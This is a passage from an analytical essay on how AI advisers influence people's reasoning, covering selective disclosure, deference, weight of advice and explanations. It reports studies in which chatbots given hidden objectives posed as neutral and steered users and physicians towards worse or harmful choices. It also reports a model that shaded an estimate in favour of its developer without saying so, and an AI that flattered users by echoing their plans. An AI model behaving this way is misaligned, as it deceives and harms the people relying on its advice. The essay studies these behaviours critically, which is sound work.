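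Selective disclosure would hardly matter if a sensible listener could treat every gap as bad news. But she can do that only if she knows that the AI has the missing fact. A chatbot may have no information about a supplement's side effects, so when it mentions none, she may not be able to tell whether it found nothing or is withholding bad news.

She also has to know what the AI favours. *Value Leakage* describes a test in which a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't tell the user that the choice of company had affected its estimate. Leading models often differed widely on the same test. Shading an estimate isn't quite the same as leaving out a fact, but a user who doesn't know what an adviser favours also can't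 tell which facts it might be leaving out.

Omissions are also harder to notice when there are many relevant facts. People notice when a rating from 1 to 5 is missing, but hundreds of facts bear on which job to take, and any answer omits most of them. An AI that doesn't mention the pension scheme then seems to be just keeping its answer short. People may also fail to infer that an omitted fact is unfavourable, even when they could. In laboratory games run by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, silence usually meant a bad score, but players weren't suspicious enough of it.

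People who suspect that advice is slanted still can't recover the information it leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI that aims for accuracy but also tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who expect the tilt can correct for the part they can predict, but they still learn less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. People who underestimate the tilt mistake flattery for information.

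A listener can sometimes expose an omission by asking. If the player says "What's the case against tomatoes?", an AI that won't lie has to mention the cooking time or visibly avoid the question, which would suggest that it is leaving something out.

### Leaving out evidence for the listener's own good

An adviser may also withhold a fact to help someone reach the right conclusion. Suppose the AI has worked out that tomato soup is worth making despite the long cooking time, but expects the player to overreact to the wait. It mentions the score but not the time, and she correctly concludes that she should fetch tomatoes.

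Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It occurs when a speaker tries to persuade a listener of a conclusion the speaker sincerely thinks is true and justified, but deliberately withholds a fact for fear that it would mislead her. The listener might count that fact as important evidence against the conclusion, and she has no compelling reason to expect the speaker to withhold it. This last condition excludes much ordinary advocacy. Customers know that a salesman will talk up the product, and jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, so they can allow for what they aren't hearing.

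Breakey argues that the AI has wronged the player even though it gave her good reasons for a true conclusion. She would naturally want to decide on all the evidence that she considers relevant, and she hasn't agreed to less. The method would also stop working if the AI were open about it, since saying "I'm leaving something out in case it puts you off" would lead her to look for the missing fact.

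Breakey's next argument concerns respect for the user's reasoning. The AI assumed that she would weigh the cooking time badly, so it weighed it for her without telling her. She can't show that the assumption was wrong, or make a mistake and learn from it. Her belief is also fragile. When she notices how long the soup takes, she may give up on tomatoes and stop trusting the AI, and she will be just as likely to overreact to the next wait.

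Even an AI that reasons much better than the player isn't entitled to make her decisions for her. This matters more when facts and values are hard to separate, as they usually are. A player may dislike standing around waiting for soup and be happy to give up some points to avoid it. An AI that treats the cooking time as a mere source of error has decided for her that this dislike shouldn't count.

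The AI also can't be sure that its conclusion is right. Breakey points out that people who interfere with others' thinking tend to overrate their own, and that withholding the evidence prevents others from correcting them. If the AI had mentioned the wait, the player might have told it that she meant to start the soup early and chop onions in the meantime.

Breakey considers the objection that people put up with catchy jingles, attractive packaging and perfume, which influence them without giving reasons, so it seems odd to object to an influence that does give reasons. Breakey replies that someone who suspects a jingle of swaying her can think it over calmly. Thinking it over doesn't help against selective disclosure, because she will be reasoning from the slanted evidence. By the same reasoning, leaving out the cooking time can be worse than standing in front of the onions. A player who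 has heard only about the score thinks she has already considered whether she wants onions, whereas a player who finds the AI in her way can still ask herself that question.

A speaker can't excuse leaving out evidence by saying that people are responsible for their own beliefs and can look for more information. A listener doesn't know what the speaker left out, and we don't excuse a lie just because the victim could have checked it. Breakey makes an exception for evidence that the speaker knows the listener already has, because the listener can bring it up herself.

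The hardest objection is that having true beliefs sometimes matters more than how people come by them. If a patient is likely to misread a rare side effect and refuse a drug that would save his life, keeping quiet about it may seem kind. Breakey grants that consequences might justify this in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but thinks they don't normally justify overriding someone's consent. The philosopher Stephen John goes further, arguing that climate scientists may have good reason to hide some of how science works, because laypeople have an idealised picture of it and would wrongly lose confidence in sound results. Breakey answers that this treats people's beliefs as means to an end, and that people would trust the scientists less if they discovered the concealment.

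That answer seems right for a policy, even if a single omission might occasionally be justified. An AI company that trains its model to leave out misleading truths applies the rule to every user. Breakey worries that institutions that start by suppressing misleading facts can end up suppressing inconvenient ones. He is more lenient towards someone writing for a large audience, who can't address every reader's concerns, but that reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, which talks to one person at a time and can ask what matters to them.

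Much depends on what the listener expects, and with AI that is often unclear. Breakey describes a similar uncertainty about doctors, who may try to persuade patients to accept a treatment but also need their informed consent. People who open a shop's chatbot should probably expect sales talk, but someone who asks a general assistant about running shoes has no reason to expect it if she doesn't know that a shoe company is paying for the answer.

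### An experiment with hidden objectives

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested the effect of an adviser that presents itself as neutral but steers people towards a worse option. This isn't rational manipulation in Breakey's sense, because the adviser doesn't believe that its conclusion is good for the listener.

The researchers recruited 233 people in China and through an online platform and gave each three imaginary decisions. About half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss product and an online clothes shop. The rest chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and a difficult boss. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. Participants rated all four, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

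The chatbots all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The neutral one had instructions to help the user find the most suitable option. The researchers gave the second a hidden objective: 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular worse option, 50 for either of the other worse ones and 0 for the best. It also had instructions to appear neutral. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulative tactics. All three had the user's personality scores and instructions to make the user feel that she had reached the conclusion on her own.

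The user had a budget of $150 for the fitness tracker. The best option cost $140 and had thousands of good reviews. The chatbots with a hidden objective were meant to promote a $130 tracker that had no reviews and that customers could only pre-order from the seller's website.

The table gives the share of decisions in which people switched to a worse option or towards the best one, and the share of people who called the chatbot helpful. A switch between worse options counts as a switch to a worse option.

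| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Called the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
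| Called the chatbot helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

A hidden objective therefore raised the rate of switching to a worse purchase by about 33 percentage points, and to a worse way of coping by about 30. The list of tactics added no measurable effect to either. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the study in September 2026. According to *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), from the newsletter Nonalgorithmic, chatbots with a hidden objective raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times in the published analysis.

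The label "worse" is better justified for the purchases than for the emotional problems. A tracker that may not exist is a bad buy for almost anyone. But the researchers ranked the ways of coping by what usually helps people, so someone who would rather tell her friend exactly how angry she is hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Without being asked, 13.2% of people who discussed purchases with the second chatbot mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, as did 28.9% of those who discussed purchases with the third. Nearly four in five people still called the third chatbot helpful for purchases, though they were significantly less likely to call it helpful than the neutral one.

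### How much of the effect came from omission

Sabour and colleagues didn't vary omission, falsehood and pressure separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to these percentages. The chatbot without the list of tactics got the same results as the one with it, so the list was unnecessary. But the chatbot without the list may still have used those tactics, since a model whose goal is to win points may flatter people or invent facts without being told to.

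In conversations about purchases, 29.8% of the third chatbot's replies played on pleasant feelings, for example by telling the user to imagine how happy she would be with the product. Another 23.1% drew attention away from a drawback, and 15.8% presented a drawback as a benefit. Only 3.9% invented evidence, 3.0% claimed false urgency and 2.4% appealed to guilt. In conversations about emotional problems, 45.8% of replies played on pleasant feelings, 14.4% drew attention away from a drawback and 1.9% invented evidence.

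Diversion is the tactic closest to selective disclosure, so steering by selection was far more common than outright invention or pressure. But a common tactic isn't necessarily an effective one, since one invented expert endorsement might settle a decision that ten cheerful remarks had left open. If the chatbot had spread its inventions at random over conversations of about eleven replies, roughly a third of conversations would have contained at least one. The labels are also only a rough guide to truthfulness, because a reply that plays on pleasant feelings can be true or false.

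Withholding facts probably explains little of the effect on purchases, because participants had read the descriptions of all four products before the conversation. They had already seen that one tracker had no reviews, for example, though the chatbot could keep them from dwelling on it. The chatbot could also leave out what the facts added up to. Another tracker cost $120 plus at least $5 a month, which would exceed a $150 budget by the seventh month, and a good adviser would have said so. Every chatbot had to keep its replies to one or two sentences, so the neutral one also left most things out, but it had no reason to choose the facts that counted against a particular option.

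Researchers could separate the causes by giving several chatbots the same hidden objective but different rules. One would have to mention every important drawback, another could omit things but not say anything false, and a third would have neither restriction. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot with only a hidden goal had something like the second rule, but none of their persuasive chatbots had the first, so their results don't isolate the effect of omission either.

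Knowing the subject doesn't seem to protect people from being steered. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians decide on diagnoses and treatments in their own field with a model's help. The physicians chose harmful options at 49% of the decision points when the model was instructed to steer them towards those options, and at 2% when it was instructed to steer them towards correct ones. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision when the model was steering them towards harm, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. This comparison, too, is between whole sets of instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the model's selection of what to say.

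In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin come closest to testing advice that is honest but one-sided. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, the specialists had to choose between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

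The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in that experiment were reasonable, so nobody had to lie to the specialists or push them into a worse answer. The specialists just didn't get an equally good case for the other option. Some may have found the agent's arguments convincing, but others may have gone along with it without weighing its case, because it was doing the coding, and then repeated its arguments when asked to explain.

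## Trusting AI advice too much and too little

A player who fetches tomatoes just because the AI is usually right about soup is deferring to the AI, much as a patient defers to a doctor by taking a tablet just because the doctor prescribed it. Everyone has to defer like this in everyday life. But deference raises a difficulty for the view that advice respects people by giving them something to weigh, because people who defer don't weigh the advice.

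People can also misjudge how much to trust an adviser. Over-reliance means giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and discounting means giving it less.

### When it makes sense to defer

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known account of deference, mainly to authorities that give orders, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). One of his examples is an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours can't agree who should pay for a broken fence and ask an arbitrator to decide. The arbitrator should base the ruling on the reasons that already applied to the neighbours, such as who broke the fence. The ruling then replaces those reasons. A neighbour who weighed up the dispute again, with the ruling as one more consideration, would count the same reasons twice and defeat the purpose of asking.

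Raz thought that replacing one's own weighing in this way is reasonable on one main condition. The person must be likely to act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the authority than by working out for herself what those reasons require. An AI that knows the scoring and the cooking times meets this condition for a player who knows neither and wants to win, but not for a player who just likes making onion soup, because the AI is an expert on something she doesn't care about. Raz later added that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. That is probably true of soup in a timed game, but it isn't true of whom to marry, even if a matchmaking program has an excellent record.

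The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that meeting Raz's condition isn't enough for authority. I might do better by following everything a financial expert tells me about my savings, but that gives the expert no right to my obedience. The objection seems correct, and it matters for an AI that might give orders because its judgement is better. But it doesn't refute Raz's condition as an account of when it is sensible to let somebody else's judgement replace your own.

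Someone who defers on this basis still has to use her judgement to decide whether the adviser is reliable on this subject and whether its advice serves her aims. She can also catch some mistakes without redoing the adviser's work. For example, a driver who follows a satnav without consulting a map can still refuse to drive into a lake. Raz pointed out that a great mistake need not be a clear one. The total of thirty numbers can be out by thousands without anyone noticing until they add it up again, while a tiny error is obvious if the total is a whole number and exactly one of the thirty has a decimal fraction.

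### Fair and unfair appeals to authority

If it is reasonable to defer only to a reliable adviser, it is worth giving people evidence of reliability. An AI that says "I've compared 500 games in this kitchen" appeals to its own authority and also gives the player a decent reason to listen.

A fair appeal has to be relevant to the advice. A model's scores on medical exams are evidence of whether it has identified the right drug, but not of whether a patient would accept nausea in return for a few more months of life. The listener, or someone she could ask, must also be able to check whether the appeal is true. Most people will never look up a trial that an adviser names, but anyone who does can find out if the adviser has misreported it.

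An AI adviser should be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says "I'm 90% sure" a hundred times, it should be right about ninety times. If it says "definitely" every time, people can't tell which of its claims to think harder about.

Some appeals to authority only silence questions. "You aren't qualified to argue with me" is about the listener, so even if it's true, it doesn't help her judge the advice. The robot that said it knew the best way to carry a table was more polite, but its partners couldn't check its claim either. To tell whether an appeal does more than silence questions, the listener can ask "How do you know?" and see whether the adviser has an answer.

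Even when people can check advice, they may not do it. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot promoted either the better or the worse of two funds. The better fund wasn't obvious at first sight, but participants could have worked it out. According to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), one provider was always cheaper overall, whatever amount a participant chose to contribute, and participants earned more if they chose well. The chatbot still drew many of them to the worse fund.

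### What deference costs

Suppose an AI adviser is reliable and its user is right to trust it. One objection to her deferring without understanding is that she doesn't develop the skill to decide for herself and the choice is less fully her own.

Landes, Francis and Everett draw a similar contrast for moral advice in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Being convinced by a language model's reasons can help someone grow morally and intellectually, whereas deferring to the model only gives her its conclusion. If she defers to it about breaking a promise and a friend asks why she broke it, "the AI said it was all right" is a poor answer even when the AI was correct. She has also learned only what to do about this promise, which doesn't help her decide about the next one.

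A person's feeling that a choice is hers is a bad guide to whether she has lost ownership of it. The data specialists who followed an AI agent to the side it had been assigned mostly thought the final recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who ran experiments on how people reason with an AI at hand, call the general pattern "cognitive surrender". According to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment blog, they found that it inflates people's confidence. Someone who has stopped thinking about a problem may therefore feel surer of the answer than when she was working on it.

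The objection is weaker than it seems, because nobody has time to understand everything. A pianist who lets an app do her tax return loses a skill she never wanted and has an extra evening to play the piano. Losing a skill matters when she wants to be able to do the task herself or will have to do it without the adviser.

Advice from an AI does not always weaken skill. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes an analysis of nearly 750,000 moves in the board game Go, which found that players made better decisions when they used strategies an AI had suggested. Go players can practise against a program stronger than any professional, but they then have to find their own moves against a human opponent instead of asking the AI for each one.

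### How much weight to give advice

Deferring completely and ignoring advice completely are the ends of a scale, and psychologists have a standard measure of where someone falls on it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman organising a charity dinner expects 100 guests. An AI forecasts 160, and she changes her estimate to 130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100), or 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had stuck to 100 and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure.

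Whether 0.5 is too much or too little depends on how accurate she and the AI are. The best weight is the square of her typical error divided by the sum of the squares of her error and the AI's. If she is typically out by 20 and the AI by 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. Her final estimate should have been 148, so she has discounted the advice. If the AI is typically out by 40 instead, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 1,600), or 0.2. Her final estimate should then have been 112, so a weight of 0.5 is over-reliance.

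The table shows how far out her final estimates would typically be over many such forecasts.

| What she does with the advice | AI's typical error is 10 | AI's typical error is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20 | 20 |
| Goes halfway | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| Gives it the best weight | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| Adopts it | 10 | 40 |

Compromising by moving halfway toward the AI's answer is worse than copying it when the AI is the accurate one, and worse than not asking when it is the inaccurate one. In each case, she would do better still by giving the AI's answer the best weight. Even an AI half as accurate as she is can improve her estimate a little, as long as she doesn't weight its answer too heavily.

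These figures assume that the errors are unbiased and independent. Unbiased means that neither she nor the AI tends to be too high or too low. If the AI always forecast 20 guests too many, she should subtract 20 before combining its forecast with hers. Independent means that her error doesn't help predict the AI's. The errors wouldn't be independent if both forecasts had started from last year's attendance. When the errors are positively correlated, her own estimate adds less. With the more accurate AI, a correlation of 0.5 raises the best weight on its forecast from 0.8 to 1, so she should use that forecast alone.

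That replaces her own weighing, in Raz's sense, and the calculation shows that it isn't always the best policy, even with a better adviser. Where her errors are independent of the AI's, her own judgement is still useful and she should give it some weight. But many decisions don't allow a compromise. If she has to choose between two venues and is right 70% of the time, while the AI is independently right 85% of the time, the AI will be right in about 71% of the cases where they disagree. She should then follow it every time, unless she has a special reason for confidence in a particular case.

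The weight of advice measures how far someone moved towards the advice, but not why. The organiser might have gone to 130 because the AI mentioned a popular speaker and she thought that would attract about thirty more people, or because she always splits the difference. A group's average weight can be 0.5 because half of them copied the advice and half ignored it. So even an ideal weight doesn't show that anybody considered any reasons, and a weight of 1 doesn't show that they deferred, because good arguments can convince someone completely.

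### Why people both avoid and prefer algorithms

Studies of how people treat advice from machines seemed for a while to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. People who had watched the model perform, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people generally gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

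Both findings can be true, because the experiments asked people to do different things after seeing different evidence. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to pick a forecaster, and those reluctant to pick the model had just seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' participants mostly adjusted an estimate without seeing how well the algorithm did. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes one mechanism that would connect the two findings. People often expect machines to be perfect, so they take a single error as a sign that the system is broken, but blame a person's error on circumstances. Someone with that expectation will trust an algorithm a great deal until they first see it make a mistake.

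People's preference for human or AI advice also depends on the topic. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated which adviser they would prefer on ten topics, from 0 for an AI to 100 for a human. The average was about 63. Participants leaned towards the AI only on technology and software, and their preference for a human was strongest on dating and relationships. Wanting different advisers for different topics is sensible, and an AI's weakness in one area is no reason to ignore its advice in another.

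*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice (2025)* found both patterns in a set of experiments with 1,176 participants. People followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when another experiment let people choose their adviser, most chose the professional. They apparently underestimated how much they would like the AI's advice. Seeing the investments' interim performance also weakened the preference for AI, since a sound recommendation can lose money for a while.

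A recent meta-analysis doesn't settle which pattern is more common in practice. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the analysis separated people who only evaluated advice from people who had to decide whether to follow it, and found a strong "human superiority effect" among the deciders. The ChatGPT experiments found the opposite among people who also had to decide. An average over many advisers and subjects may be a poor guide to how people will treat a particular good adviser.

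*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who simply dislike choosing them. People who doubt an algorithm's ability may be wrong, but ability is relevant to the decision, and better evidence could change their minds, whereas people who dislike algorithms would turn down an answer they knew to be just as good. When participants in Antoniou's experiment judged answers to economic questions, they didn't systematically favour the human ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people felt more positive about an AI's ethical advice once they had seen how good it could be. Much of the reluctance may therefore come from beliefs about quality that evidence could correct.

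People who are reluctant to accept advice may also be thinking about it more carefully. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes two experiments in which participants took longer to respond to advice from an AI than to advice from a human. The researchers fitted a model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, then decides. The threshold was higher for AI advice, which suggests that participants wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. In the second experiment, they also agreed with the AI less often when a case was difficult. If the AI was the better judge of difficult cases, this caution made their decisions worse, but they were still judging its advice for themselves.

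People also discount advice from other people. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, tournament chess players evaluated positions from past games and could revise their evaluations after getting advice from a stronger or a weaker player. They ignored too much of the advice, and the weaker players lost the most by sticking to their first evaluations.

### Liking an adviser and following it

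A person's opinion of AI advisers is a surprisingly poor predictor of how much they influence her. In *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice*, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in another whether they preferred advice from an AI or a human. Participants then played an investment game for real money, with advice from one or the other, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. Kappes and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI advice influenced people just as much when they would have preferred a human. According to a summary by Ракурс, a Ukrainian news site, this is because usefulness outweighs dislike when people make decisions.

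That may be sensible. If an AI's forecasts are as good as a person's, someone who wants to make money should give both equal weight, however she feels about AI. But it also means people can't rely on their distaste for AI to protect them. A user who says she would never let a chatbot run her life may be giving its advice as much weight as anyone else.

Conversely, people can admire an adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others had no discussion. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision and truthfully told participants whether they were talking to an AI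 or a person. They did not instruct the AI to raise donations.

People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and found its advice more convincing. This is partly because the AI wrote more, about 525 words per conversation compared with about 65 for the humans, and was far more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation. The human advisers were anonymous strangers with no particular expertise, so the ratings don't show that people would prefer an AI to a good human adviser.

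But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect, since the reported statistics suggest that the true difference between the AI and no advice could be anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1. But there was no sign that the more convincing adviser made people more generous.

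The AI may have had little effect on people because it mostly agreed with them. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. It seems to have shifted its recommendation towards what each user already had in mind.

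Advice that follows the user's own estimate is less informative than it appears. If an organiser tells an AI that she expects 100 guests and it replies that 105 sounds about right, she may think that two forecasters have independently reached similar figures. But if the AI would have said 160 had she expected 155, it has only adjusted her own estimate slightly. The AI hasn't talked her into anything, but she may now be more confident than she should be. People are also unlikely to complain about such advice, since Maier and colleagues found that participants were less likely to feel manipulated by advisers who agreed with them.

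*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* describes a contest in which an AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give away some of a £1 bonus. The AI got them to give about 15 pence more than the canvassers did. The sums and participants differed from those in the lottery experiment, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an adviser's aim can matter more than how trustworthy people find it.

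Features unrelated to accuracy affect how much people trust and follow an adviser, though not always in the same direction. According to PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, people were more willing to accept investment advice from an AI when it had a name. Their sense that the adviser cared about their finances mattered most, and their view of its ability to analyse data mattered less. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice from an AI alone or from an AI working with a human. Customers followed the advice more when a human was involved, mainly because the human's presence made it more appealing, not because they thought it was better.

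By contrast, in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, people who found an AI more humanlike were less likely to change their trivia answers after seeing its answer. Perhaps people want warmth from someone who handles their savings but don't care about it in a quiz. Either way, people can't judge how often an adviser is right from its name and friendly manner.

### Whether explanations help

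Having an AI explain its advice does not reliably get people to weigh the advice before following it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch. If checking takes as much effort as doing the work, people have little reason to check. By this standard, "the soup scores double" is a good explanation because the player can look at the scoreboard. Three paragraphs on the AI's analysis of past games would probably impress her without helping her check the advice.

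To test whether an explanation adds anything, researchers need to compare it with an empty explanation as well as with none. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal (2025)* does this with chess puzzles that teach forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Learners practised with moves that an AI recommended. Some got no explanation, some got one that contained nothing useful, and some got one they could act on. They then had to solve new puzzles, which is a better test than asking whether they found the explanations helpful, because people may well appreciate an empty one.

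The donation experiment also hints that offering reasons doesn't necessarily change minds. The AI justified its recommendations far more often than the human advisers did, but people didn't change their donations significantly more after conversations in which the adviser gave a justification. People might have considered the reasons and rejected them, or the reasons might have supported what they already planned to do.

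### A recommended chess move or an alert

An adviser can also draw attention to a decision and leave the choice to the listener. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with telling people what to do. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them the moment was critical but didn't suggest a move. In the rest, they had no help.

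Players did best at critical moments when they were shown the best move, but on the moves that followed, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Alerts improved the immediate decision less, but players also played better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, alerts gave over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves. Weaker players got less out of alerts, since knowing that a position is critical does little good if they can't see what to do about it.

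Poulidis and colleagues think that recommended moves disrupted the players' thinking and reduced their effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

The positions themselves might also have been to blame. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the move a strong program rates best is best only if the player follows it up perfectly. Suppose a sacrifice wins with perfect play, but a club player would find the right continuation only 30% of the time and otherwise lose. A quiet move that she would win with 60% of the time is better advice for her. If she is advised to make the sacrifice, she may concentrate as hard as ever and still go wrong, because she doesn't understand the resulting position and would never have chosen it.

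Narayanan and colleagues instead propose recommending the move with the best expected result given how the person is likely to play afterwards. This approach could separate the explanations. If players still did worse after receiving moves that suited them, the cause would probably be that they had stopped thinking. If the drop disappeared, the positions were probably the cause.

Either explanation counts against recommendations given without reasons. A person who follows one often has to continue without the adviser, and she won't know what the move was for. Giving reasons might help with both problems, but the players didn't get any. The experiment also measured only the rest of the same game, not people's chess over months, so it doesn't show that recommendations permanently erode skill.

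Alerts fit the idea that advice should leave something for the listener to do. The player learns that this position deserves more thought, and she does the thinking herself. A recommendation is better when there is no time to think, as when a pilot has to turn to avoid another aircraft.

### When misplaced trust is the adviser's fault

All this weakens the claim that advice usually works through people's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the adviser has treated them disrespectfully. Suppose an AI tells a player, "I'm right about this six times in ten, and I'd fetch tomatoes because they score double," and she goes for the tomatoes without considering the odds or the reason. The AI has given her what she needed to make up her own mind, and it isn't at fault if she was in a hurry or preferred not to think about it.

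An AI adviser is at fault if it exploits a user's trust. For example, a company might give its AI a friendly name because customers buy more when it has one. An adviser with a hidden objective exploits trust further, because achieving that objective depends on people believing the adviser is neutral.

An adviser with good intentions can do something similar to people who trust it too little. Suppose the AI forecasting attendance at the charity dinner is more accurate than the organiser, and has noticed that she always settles halfway between her own estimate and its forecast. She expects 100 guests, the AI expects 160, and the best estimate for her to end up with is 148. To get her there, the AI would have to say 196. She would order nearly the right amount of food because of a lie. The AI would be using her caution to steer her, much as an AI that blocks the onions uses a player's preference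 for short walks. If it said instead, "My last fifty forecasts were out by about 10, and yours by about 20," she could see for herself that she should listen to it more.

An adviser is also at fault, though less seriously, if it could easily have prevented the mistake and didn't. An AI whose typical error is 40 can say so in a few words. If it speaks as confidently as one whose typical error is 10, it encourages people to give its advice too much weight, even if nobody designed it to mislead them. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, a single statement about how often the AI was wrong helped students rely on it less when it was wrong, at least later in the task.

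An AI could also make every user answer questions about the evidence before it gave a recommendation, but that would waste the time of people who had already thought it over, and some would find it insulting. In a single conversation, an AI often can't tell whether someone who agrees at once understood the reasoning or just deferred. Its developers know more, and if they can see from their records that thousands of users accept its advice just as readily when it is wrong, they can't excuse themselves by saying that each user was free to disagree.

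Silent steering doesn't depend on trust in the way advice does. An AI that stands in front of the onions will divert a player even if she thinks it is a fool, but its advice would have little influence on her. Trust therefore lets an adviser take advantage of people in a way that an AI blocking a counter can't. It also gives the listener some control, because she can stop listening once she finds out that the adviser has misled her, whereas finding out why an AI has been blocking her way won't get her to the onions any faster.

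## Which features of an influence respect reasoning

An AI can inform someone through its actions and mislead her through its words, so respecting her reasoning must depend on more than whether it speaks or acts. One way to find out what else matters is to compare different methods of influencing the same person toward the same goal.

Suppose the AI in the kitchen wants the player to fetch tomatoes, because it knows that tomato soup scores double and it wants the team to do well. It could try any of these:

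- It says, "Tomato soup scores double."
- It says, "We're nearly out of onions," although there are enough for the rest of the game.
- It makes a tomato soup and serves it while she can see the scoreboard.
- It stands in front of the onions and pretends to be stuck.

The table applies seven tests to these methods. A "yes" counts in a method's favour.

| | States the score | Exaggerates a shortage | Demonstrates the soup | Blocks the onions |
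|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can she easily tell how the AI is influencing her? | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Does the influence work through her reasoning? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the AI avoid leading her into what it regards as a mistake? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Did the AI choose the method to show her good reasons? | Usually | No | Usually | No |
| Can she easily resist? | Yes | Only if she doubts the claim | Yes | Yes, if there is a way round |
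| Can she question the AI and get a true answer? | Yes | No | If it can speak | No |
| Is she better able to judge the choice afterwards? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

No test separates the two kinds of speech from the two kinds of action, partly because the examples include an honest and a dishonest use of each. Because the examples were paired this way, they can't show how often real advice resembles the exaggeration. But changing one detail at a time can show which tests still give a sensible answer.

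### Openness

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as saying that people aren't aware of such influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. A player can't discount or refuse an influence she doesn't know about. She also can't reflect on it critically, which matters if autonomy requires some critical reflection.

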